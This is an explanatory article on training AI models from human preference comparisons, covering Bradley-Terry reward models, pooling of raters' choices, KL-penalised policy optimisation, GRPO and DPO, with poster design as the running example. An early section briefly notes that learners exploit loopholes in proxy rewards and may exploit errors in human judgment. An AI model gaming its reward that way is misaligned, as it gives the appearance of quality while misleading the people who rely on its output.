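# Learning from human choices: preference feedback as a reward for creative and engineering work

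## What is preference feedback, and when is it needed?

Preference feedback is a collection of human choices between outputs that developers use to train an AI model. In each comparison, one person looks at two outputs for the same request, such as two posters, two endings to a story or two screen layouts, and says which is better. Developers use this feedback when no program can measure the quality of the work but people can still tell better from worse. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to raise a score learned from human judgments. Companies have trained chat models this way since 2022, and makers of image generators do it too.

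### Reinforcement learning, with posters as the example

A user asks a model to design a poster for a village jazz concert, and the model produces an image. If the user repeats the request, the model produces a different image, because it gives every possible poster some probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers call a model seen this way a policy and each poster an output.

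Training adds a reward, a number given to each output that is higher for better ones. In a simple version, the computer generates eight posters for the request, gives each a reward and averages the rewards. It then makes a small adjustment, called an update, to the model's internal numbers, so that posters with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less probable. A single update does very little, but after thousands of them, over many different requests, the policy mostly produces the sort of poster that earned high rewards earlier in training.

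In symbols, write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives to output $y$ when the request is $x$, and $r(x, y)$ for the reward. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y).$$

Suppose only three posters are possible, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and rewards 1, 2 and 4. The average reward is 2. An update that moves the probabilities to 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35 raises the average to 2.3. In a game or a robot task, an output is a series of actions whose rewards are added together, but the principle is the same.

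The procedure needs only the numbers, but the model won't get better at making posters unless better posters get higher numbers, so somebody has to supply numbers that reflect quality.

### Tasks a program can check, and tasks it cannot

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward by hand as a formula over things a computer can measure. This is easy when a program can check the work, for example by running tests on a piece of code, comparing a sum with the known answer, or putting a proof through a proof checker. A reward that a program computes this way is called a verifiable reward, and where one exists, nobody needs to ask people what they prefer.

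Many requests can be checked only in part. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book about RLHF, gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A program can check the letters, but not whether the poem is any good. Similarly, software can confirm that the poster includes the date and that no text runs off the edge, but a poster can pass every such check and still be ugly. Engineering work often has both kinds of requirement, since a program can compute the weight of a bridge but can't determine whether the town will like how it looks.

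Open-ended work also has many good answers. In *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, the computer artist Karl Sims (1991) argued that when success depends on human opinion, there is no single best result, and many quite different results may be worth having. So a designer cannot simply reward posters for how closely they match one example.

Rewarding features that usually go with quality, such as strong contrast and large type in a poster, tends to fail. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the learner picks up behaviour that is merely correlated with the real goal, and in bad cases exploits loopholes in the reward formula. A policy trained on contrast and type size would probably produce posters with enormous yellow letters on black.

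People can often recognise good work that they could not produce or specify. Researchers in several fields have noticed this independently. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) describes artists who know exactly how a surface should look in a computer-generated scene but cannot find the right settings, because the settings interact in unintuitive ways. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes a similar problem in swarm robotics, where the goal is defined for the whole group. Experts could not write a reward for the single robot or demonstrate the right behaviour, but they could look at two attempts and rank them.

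Preference feedback stops being useful when people cannot tell which of two outputs is better, or can tell only after weeks of work. Their choices then reward whatever looks better at a glance. A model may learn to exploit errors in human judgment, which Kaufmann and colleagues list among the open disputes about RLHF.

### Why people compare and do not grade

People could give the posters marks out of five, and those marks could serve directly as the reward, but people use scales differently. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, noted that some members of a tasting panel spread their scores over the whole range while others stay within a small part of it. Bradley also passed on a description of the scoring scale as a "rubber yardstick", because a wide gap between the scores of two samples would shrink once the tasters had a third, better sample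 in front of them. Brochu and colleagues add that one person's scale drifts over time, and that early examples have an outsized influence on it.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings twice, once by rating each from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between pairs, with ties allowed. Each specialist handled one of three categories of painting and judged five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. The specialists used the rating scale so differently that a 3 from one did not mean the same as a 3 from another. Average ratings ranged from 2.30 for the harshest specialist to 3.65 for the most generous, and the extreme scores, 1 and 5, made up 10% of one specialist's ratings and 81% of another's.

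Comparisons produced more agreement. On a measure of how similar the experts' rankings were, where 1 means identical, comparisons reached 0.795 and ratings 0.697. When the researchers turned the ratings into choices between the same pairs, all five experts in a group agreed on 28.7% of pairs, against 42.4% when they had compared the paintings directly. The test was fairly generous to ratings, too, because the experts had reference paintings for the score levels open beside them as they rated. (It was less generous in another way: the comparisons always came second, when the experts already knew the paintings.)

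This improvement is real but not enormous, and the comparisons took about 108 expert-hours, while the ratings took about 7. Much of that gap comes from the number of judgments (45,900 comparisons and 3,750 ratings), and comparisons kept their advantage in agreement when the researchers made the numbers equal. Still, ratings are a faster way to roughly sort a large pile. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) recommends using both when the aim is to find the best few candidates, with thumbs-up ratings first to find out roughly which are good, then comparisons to separate the ones near the top. Early comparisons are easily wasted, for instance on the two worst candidates.

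Unlike a rating, a comparison also doesn't show whether either poster is good, since the winner may just be the less bad of two failures. This matters less for reinforcement learning than one might expect, because the update described above depends only on how far each poster's reward lies from the average for the same request. Adding ten points to every reward would change nothing. Training needs the order of the outputs and the size of the gaps between them, and comparisons can supply both if there are enough of them.

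Preference feedback can also compare more than two options at once. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of collecting opinions from 360 people, who were steering a program that either summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. They point out that each choice between two options carries little information, and that such choices can contradict one another, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They recommend that people rank several options at once and show how far apart those options are. Each round took longer when people ranked more options. Rating a single photograph also took longer than choosing between two, but with text there was no clear difference.

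### Ratings, demonstrations, edits and clicks

Comparisons are one of many kinds of human feedback, and much of the rest can be converted into them. For the poster model the conversions look like this:

| What the person does | Comparisons this yields |
|---|---|
| Picks the better of two posters | One |
| Ranks four posters | Six, one for each pair |
| Picks a favourite out of four | Three; the order of the other three stays unknown |
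| Rates several posters for one request from 1 to 5 | One for each pair with unequal ratings |
| Edits a poster that the model made | One: the edited version over the original |
| Designs a poster from scratch | None directly |
| Upvotes, downloads or accepts a poster | None for certain; it depends on what else the person saw |

Converting edits into preferences follows the definition in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which treats a correction as a change that makes the result better than the original. An edit gives more information than a choice because it also shows what was wrong, but someone has to be able to make it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly distinguishes demonstrations and corrections, which a person has to generate, from comparisons, which only require a person to react.

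A poster designed from scratch is a demonstration, which the model can learn to imitate. Developers of chat models have relied heavily on demonstrations, training first on answers that people wrote and then on comparisons. Demonstrations have limits that comparisons avoid. They require a person who can do the task well, and a model that learns from them struggles to outperform that person. Kaufmann and colleagues also mention that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, a designer with an hour to spare makes a poster that can be finished in an hour, but may well prefer something more ambitious from a model that needs ten seconds.

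Upvotes, downloads and accepted suggestions are implicit signals, which people give while doing something else. They are plentiful and easy to collect, but hard to interpret. A picture may collect more upvotes than another because more people saw it, and a programmer who accepts a suggested line of code may have found it passable without seeing an alternative. Some products address this by having users choose between outputs during ordinary use. Image generators commonly show several pictures for each request, and Lambert reports that the companies train on which one the user selects. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers and asked which they prefer. In one example that Lambert reproduces, the two answers are nearly the same, so the user's choice would be close to random.

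### A short history

The idea of measuring quality through choices is about a century old. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. People judge these inconsistently and may prefer one sample today and the other tomorrow. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure quality, reasoning that the more reliably one sample wins, the further apart the two are on the scale. In the simplest version of the law, a sample that wins 84% of the time is about twice as far ahead of its rival as one that wins 69%. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a similar model, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Ernst Zermelo had arrived at the same model in 1929 while studying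 chess. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* (1982) retells one of Bradley and Terry's examples, in which two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One taster chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other taster chose it in 7 of 10. Pooling their choices hid this disagreement and made the three diets look much alike.

Designers of interactive tools came to the same idea from another direction. Sims's 1991 program showed a small population of computer-generated images, let the user pick one or two, and bred the next generation from them by random mutation. *Artificial Creativity* (Fifield, 1994) describes how visitors to the Centre Georges Pompidou in Paris could try it by choosing a favourite from sixteen pictures, after which sixteen variations on it appeared. Unlike Sims's program, the tool of Brochu and colleagues modelled the user's taste. It estimated from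 a person's choices between two images how much the person would like images not yet shown, and used the estimate to decide which pair to show next.

Preferences entered reinforcement learning in 2011, when two research groups independently proposed learning from them instead of from a reward. In the version by Akrour and colleagues, a robot shows a new behaviour, an expert says whether it beats the best one so far, and the robot revises its estimate of what the expert wants before trying again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) combined this loop with deep neural networks, using comparisons between video clips of one or two seconds. The name RLHF came later, in work on language models from 2021 and 2022. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and traced the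 use of feedback in this field back to before large language models. Chat models turned the practice into an industry. In an interface that Anthropic published in 2022, a worker talks with the model and marks a preference between two answers on an eight-point scale, but training uses only which answer was preferred. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with all of its human preference data and the methods behind it, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the feedback for the latest models still comes from people.

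## How do comparisons become a reward?

A policy produces more outputs during training than people can judge. Christiano and colleagues ruled out using human judgments directly as the reward because their learners needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Developers instead collect a limited number of comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any output. The policy then trains on these scores.

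### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(A)$ for the score of poster A. The model assumes that

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(A)}$ gives the second form. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any gap between scores into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point raises that to 73%, two points to 88%, and three points to 95%. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, not a law of nature.

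In training, the choices are known and the scores are not. The computer starts with some set of scores, works out what probability they gave to each choice that people actually made, and charges a loss for each comparison:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

This is the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for a model that sorts things into two classes. If the scores give the person's choice a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.30. Training then adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss, which is the same as finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

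### An example with three posters

Suppose people compare each pair of three posters, A, B and C, ten times. With all scores at zero, the total loss is 20.8. The best possible scores are about 0.69 for A, 0.14 for C and 0 for B, which reduce the loss to 19.8.

| Pair | Result | What the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 8 to 2 | 6.7 to 3.3 |
| B against C | 6 to 4 | 4.7 to 5.3 |
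| A against C | 5 to 5 | 6.3 to 3.7 |

C ends up above B, although B won their direct contest, because the scores depend on each poster's total wins, regardless of which opponents it beat. The slope of the loss with respect to a poster's score is the number of wins the current scores predict for that poster, minus the number it actually had. So training raises the score of any poster that has won more than predicted, lowers the score of any that has won less, and stops when predicted and actual wins match for every poster. A has 13 wins, C has 9 and B has 8.

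*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) shows this by reversing a cycle of choices. If we reverse one choice of A over B, one of B over C and one of C over A, every poster loses one win and gains another, so the win totals and fitted scores stay the same. Doing this twice to the results above changes them to 6 to 4 for A over B, 6 to 4 for C over B, and 7 to 3 for A over C. C now beats B in their direct comparisons, even though the fitted scores are unchanged.

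*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that total wins determine the ranking only in a balanced design, where every pair meets equally often. If some posters face harder opponents than others, the model adjusts for this, so a poster that wins half its contests against strong rivals can score higher than one that wins most of its contests against weak ones.

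With only ten comparisons per pair, B's win over C may be luck. Even if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, about one sample in eight would fit it this badly. With a thousand comparisons per pair in the same proportions, luck would no longer plausibly explain the result, but the fitted scores would be the same.

The comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, so setting B's score to zero is a convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero because the comparisons did not determine the rewards' absolute level. People also compare only outputs for the same request, so a score of 3 for a jazz poster and 5 for a dentist's leaflet does not mean the leaflet is better. This doesn't matter for training, which uses only the gaps between rewards for the same request.

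A poster that wins every comparison has no finite best score, because the loss keeps falling as its score rises. One remedy is to add a small penalty for large scores, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) do in their analysis in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

### Ties, mistakes and strong preferences

Sometimes people see no difference between two outputs, or cannot compare them. Christiano and colleagues let their raters say either. They threw out the pairs that raters could not compare and counted a tie as half a choice for each side, which pulls the two scores together. Ten ties between posters A and C then have the same effect as a 5 to 5 split, so the reward model gives the same scores whether the audience finds the two equally good or half love A and half love C.

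Statisticians have also extended the Bradley-Terry model to make a tie a third possible result. In the version by Davidson, which *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) sets out for players in a tournament, the three results have probabilities in proportion to

$$e^{r(A)} \text{ (A wins)}, \qquad e^{r(B)} \text{ (B wins)}, \qquad e^{\eta + (r(A) + r(B))/2} \text{ (tie)},$$

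where $\eta$ sets how common ties are. With $\eta = 0$, a third of comparisons between equally good posters end in a tie, but only 12% do when the scores are four points apart. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) brought this model and a similar one by Rao and Kupper into the training of language models. Neither is any use if the collectors never offered people a tie button. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which trained rewards with such a model, suggests human-labelled datasets with ties as a next step.

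People also make mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong picture. In the plain formula, the chance of choosing the worse output shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, and at six points it is about 1 in 400. A single slip on such a pair then costs a loss of 6, as much as almost nine coin tosses, and training will squeeze together the scores of a very good and a very bad output to reduce that cost. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time:

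$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = 0.9\,\sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) + 0.05.$$

The share of answers treated as random, 10%, was assumed rather than measured. The rationale was that people make errors at some constant rate, even when the choice is easy. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so at least 5% of choices go to the worse output however large the gap is, and no single comparison can add more than 3 to the loss.

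People who collect preference data often also ask how much better the preferred output is. Meta used this information to train the reward models for Llama 2's chat models, training them to score the two outputs further apart when the preference was stronger. For example, if the chosen output had a rating of 5 and the rejected one a 2, training would subtract a margin of 3 from the difference in reward scores before computing the loss. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less at larger scale.

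### Scoring posters that nobody has compared

A list of scores for A, B and C doesn't include the new posters that a policy makes in training. So $r$ has to be a function that takes any request and output and returns a number. In practice, it is a neural network.

For text, developers usually start with a trained language model, which turns a passage into a long list of numbers that summarise it. They add one more layer, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a single score. Researchers call the combined network a scalar reward model, a scalar being a single number. For each comparison, the computer runs the chosen and rejected outputs through the same network, computes the loss from the difference between their scores and adjusts the network's weights slightly. Lambert writes that developers typically go through the comparisons only once, because repeated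 passes make the network fit those particular examples too closely.

The same weights produce every score, so one comparison affects the scores of outputs nobody has looked at. If people keep rejecting posters with crowded lettering, the network can learn to give crowded posters low scores, including posters for events that never came up in the comparisons. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues used comparisons between whole clips of a robot's behaviour to learn a reward for each moment, by treating a clip's score as the sum of the scores of its moments.

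The Bradley-Terry model is not an obvious fit for preference data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that it came from games between many players, whereas the outputs in a preference dataset are only sparsely compared with one another. They prove how quickly a neural-network reward model's error shrinks as comparisons accumulate. In practice, these models' accuracy depends on the kind of work, and their accuracy on stories is a separate question.

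When people rank several outputs at once, developers can split the ranking into pairs, but those pairs overlap. For InstructGPT, an early chat model, OpenAI put all the comparisons for one request in a single update so that the network would not overfit to them. The Plackett-Luce model instead treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all the outputs, then the best of those left, and so on. With the scores from the example, A comes first 48% of the time, and C then beats B 53% of the time, so the ranking A, C, B has a probability of 26%.

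### Pooling many people's choices

Ranking posters by total wins is equivalent to a Borda count, a very old election method in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues define the equivalent for comparisons as the average chance that an output is chosen over the others, which in the poster example is 65% for A, 45% for C and 40% for B. They prove that Bradley-Terry training on randomly selected pairs always ranks outputs in this order, whatever unrecorded differences lie behind the choices, such as differences in people's tastes or in the criteria they used.

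This can harm a minority of users. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and can mention Pell Grants, US aid for students from poor families. Suppose 80% of users are well off and would rather not see this information, while the other 20% need it. The comparisons then favour leaving it out by 4 to 1, and the reward model scores the answer without it 1.4 points higher. If seeing the information lowers a well-off student's benefit by 1 unit and raises a poor student's by 10, including it would raise the average benefit by 1.2 units. But the comparisons would be the same if the poor student gained 1,000 units, because each one records only which answer the person preferred.

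A majority can lose as well. Say 60% of the audience ranks three posters A, B, C and the other 40% ranks them B, C, A. Most people prefer A to either rival, but B gets the highest score because it wins 70% of its comparisons on average, while A wins 60%. Everybody ranks C below B, which raises B's average, and without C, A would have won. The 60% could also make A win by falsely claiming to like B least. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that data labellers have this incentive in general, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise predicts that RLHF will leave some majorities dissatisfied, smooth away rare but important preferences, and encourage strategic labelling.

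Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when people differ only by random variation that is much the same for every output, the order learned from their pooled comparisons matches the order of average benefit. They also show that no method can guarantee this in general from anonymous comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Researchers tested the effect of mixed criteria on a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers gave reward models pairs of answers to requests designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. A model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs, one trained only on the harmlessness half did so in 4%, and one trained on both did so in 25%. These are small models from 2023, but a reward model for posters could blend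 criteria in the same way if some raters judged legibility and others originality.

Their proposed remedy is a reward model that gives each output a range of scores, which is wide where the hidden differences matter. When they used the bottom of the range as the reward, one version scored the harmful answer higher in only 13% of pairs, while its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Using the bottom of the range makes sense for avoiding harm, but for posters it might favour inoffensive designs over ones that some people love.

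### Does taste behave as the model assumes?

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that quality lies on a single scale, people's tastes stay stable while they label, preferences do not form cycles, and a choice between two outputs does not depend on which other outputs are available. Lambert reviews similar conditions from economic theory in *Lecture 8* and concludes that essentially none of them hold in RLHF. Experiments with pictures suggest that this conclusion is too strong, at least for fairly simple judgments.

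Kattner and Gast (2022), in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, had 144 people choose between all 190 pairs of 20 abstract paintings. A model that gave each painting a single score fit the choices with no detectable misfit. The scores predicted that the best-liked painting would beat the least-liked one 94% of the time, and it won 137 of 144 choices, or 95%. A sample of this size could miss small failures, but this is a good result for such a simple model.

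Choices between photographs of faces failed the same test. One set of scores did not fit the choices of 196 people, but separate sets for female and male participants did, though misfit is also harder to detect in smaller groups. Kattner and Gast suggest that people judge male and female faces partly on different grounds. I expect a similar problem with any audience that has two distinct tastes.

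Belchev, Bodner and Fawcett (2018), in *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings*, asked 704 students to choose between two abstract paintings of average beauty, then showed them the same pair again after six other choices. About 10% switched. The share rose to between 14% and 17% when the choices in between had paired the painting they first chose with more beautiful ones and the other painting with uglier ones. So what people have just seen affects their choices only slightly.

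The researchers had picked pairs that divided earlier students almost evenly. If each student had chosen at random, half of them would have switched. The even split therefore arose mostly because students disagreed with each other, not because they were undecided, which makes the problems of pooling more serious. Memory may explain some of this stability, however, since students who later identified their first choice correctly had switched only 6% of the time, compared with 69% for those who got it wrong. Tastes can also change with exposure. Kattner and Gast's participants liked the paintings more after the comparisons than before, and the increase was larger for some artists than for others.

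No set of scores can reproduce choices that run in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the painting experiment, participants averaged 39 such circles each, while random choice would have produced about 285. When Kattner and Gast pooled everyone's choices, only 2 of 1,140 sets of three paintings violated the expected order. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also describes such violations as relatively scarce.

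A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members do. If one person ranks three posters A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three posters the same score. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences only if there are no such cycles. They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of outputs grows, if at least three people draw their rankings at random from a broad family of distributions. A single cycle anywhere among the outputs is enough to satisfy this second theorem, and a few cycles may do little harm. For example, two odd triples out of 1,140 did not stop the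 scores from fitting the paintings well. Cycles among the very best outputs would matter more, because training makes those outputs more probable.

The assumption of **independence from the other options** probably fails most clearly for outputs that are nearly the same. Suppose a designer corrects a spelling mistake in a poster, and 99% of people choose the corrected version over the original, which puts their scores 4.6 points apart. If the corrected version then ties with a poster in a completely different style, the model predicts that the original would beat that poster only 1% of the time. But people who like the original's style would mostly forgive the spelling mistake, so the original might win 45% of the time. Comparisons made from edits often involve outputs this similar, so they can make small improvements look enormous.

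### Reward models that read two outputs at once

A scalar reward model scores one output at a time. A generative reward model is a language model that takes the request and both outputs and picks the better one, often after writing out reasons. Developers can use an existing language model for this or train one further on human choices. In an early test, a language model trained on users' choices matched Bradley-Terry reward models on familiar kinds of request and did better on unfamiliar ones.

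A model that reads both outputs together can notice a difference that matters only for this pair, such as the corrected spelling, without having to give each poster a score that holds against every other poster. It can also reproduce cycles, though this is not always an advantage, because language models produce cycles of their own when they make repeated comparisons. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces these cycles to a mixture of several orderings, each consistent on its own, much like those of the three people above.

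One design in between is the general preference model, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes. It gives each output a list of numbers instead of one score, and combines two outputs' lists with a formula whose result changes sign when the outputs are swapped. For example, three posters could sit at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock on a clock face, with each beating any other that is less than half a turn clockwise from it. No single scale could express the resulting cycle, in which the poster at 12 beats the one at 4, which beats the one at 8, which beats the one at 12.

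Reinforcement learning needs a number for each output, which judging pairs does not directly provide. A scalar model can score eight posters in eight runs, but they form 28 pairs, which take 56 runs if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the poster shown first. The simplest way to turn these comparisons into rewards is to count each poster's wins against the other seven. This is again a Borda count, so a more sophisticated judge does not by itself change how disagreements between people are settled.

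Nash learning from human feedback avoids this step. It trains two policies against each other and rewards each one when its output is preferred to the other's. Liu and colleagues show that if no output beats every other by a majority, the trained policy keeps producing a variety of outputs, whereas ordinary RLHF tends to collapse onto the highest-scoring one unless something restrains it. If one output does beat all the others, Nash learning produces only that output. The audience that split 60 to 40 would always get poster A, which is the 40%'s least favourite.

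## How does the learned reward change what the model produces?

A reward model can score any output, so a developer could train the policy only to raise that score. In the example, poster A scores 0.69, C scores 0.14 and B scores 0. A policy trained only on these scores would eventually produce only A, because any probability left on B or C lowers the average score. People preferred A only mildly, so the comparisons don't justify such a large shift. Developers therefore usually penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning.

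### The objective and its solution

This charge is the KL penalty. With it, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero when the two give every output the same probability, and it grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that the reference model rarely produces. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a further reason for the penalty, which is that the reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it learned from.

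The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each output's old probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to 1. If the three posters start out equally probable, the formula gives these results:

| | Reference model | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
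| Poster A | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.995 |
| Poster C | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.004 |
| Poster B | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.001 |
| Average reward | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.05 | 1.06 |

At $\beta = 1$ the policy produces A twice as often as B, which matches the fitted scores' prediction that people choose A over B two times in three. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises that ratio to its tenth power, about 1,000 to 1, so a mild preference becomes near certainty and the policy loses almost all its variety.

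*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that no other policy does better. The proof rewrites the objective as $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The formula for $\pi^*$ is much older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists derived it for their own problems in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

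The reference model matters as much as the reward. Suppose the reference model produces poster A with probability 1%, and B and C split the rest equally. Training raises A's probability to 1.8% at $\beta = 1$ and to 80% at $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model never produces a poster, no reward can make the trained model produce it.

### One update, step by step

Nobody can apply the formula directly to real work, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible poster or story. Developers instead approach the solution through many small updates, using outputs that the policy has just produced. A policy-gradient update on one output has four steps:

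1. The policy produces an output, say poster A, and the reward model scores it at 0.69.
2. The computer subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the average reward for this request. Here the average is 0.28, and the difference of 0.41 is the output's advantage.
3. The computer works out how a small change in each of the policy's internal numbers, or weights, would change the logarithm of A's probability.
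4. It moves every weight in the direction that makes A more probable, by an amount proportional to the advantage. If the advantage is negative, it moves them the other way.

In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights, $b$ for the baseline and $\alpha$ for the size of the step,

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

A toy policy has one weight per poster and picks each poster with probability proportional to the exponential of its weight. An update with a step size of 0.1 raises the probability of poster A from 33.3% to 34.3%.

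The logarithm corrects for how often each output is sampled. A common output receives many more updates than a rare one, but the slope of the logarithm is the slope of the probability divided by the probability, which cancels this advantage. The baseline leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates vary much less. Without it, if all rewards were positive, every update would make the sampled output more probable, even if the output was bad, and the policy would improve only because the probabilities of good outputs were raised more.

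Developers can apply the KL penalty by subtracting $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each output's reward before the update. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many developers now switch the penalty off when they train reasoning models on verifiable rewards. Developers have more reason to keep it with a learned reward, which becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from outputs like those it was trained on.

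Early chat models used a more elaborate version, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It reuses each batch of outputs for a few updates and limits how much those updates can change the policy. With a limit of 20%, for example, PPO stops pushing up the probability of an output with a positive advantage once it has risen by 20%. PPO also trains a second large network to supply the baseline, which takes a lot of memory.

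### GRPO: scoring outputs against each other

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, removes the extra network. Its baseline is the average reward of a group of outputs for the same request, as in the earlier example with eight posters, and it also divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

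Suppose a group of four contains A twice, C once and B once. The mean reward is 0.38 and the standard deviation is 0.31, so each A gets an advantage of about +1.0, C gets −0.8 and B gets −1.2. The update makes C less probable even though its reward is positive, because that reward is below the group's mean. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64.

This suits reward models that learned from comparisons, since GRPO ignores the absolute level of the scores.

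Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small gaps between scores. If four posters score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the last one gets an advantage of +1.7, the same as if it had won by ten points. This can be useful in mathematics, where a single correct answer among many failures may be worth learning from. But with a learned reward for creative work, a gap of 0.01 is probably noise. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out.

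### DPO: training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips both the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. It starts by turning the solution above around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

So the reward of an output can be read off from how much more probable the best policy makes it, except for the term with $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same request. Both contain the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the loss for reward models gives a loss for the policy itself:

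$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right).$$

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every comparison is 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. Each update then makes the chosen output more probable and the rejected one less probable. The steps are larger for the comparisons the policy gets most wrong. On the thirty poster comparisons, with $\beta = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, the toy policy would end at 48% for A, 28% for C and 24% for B, as before.

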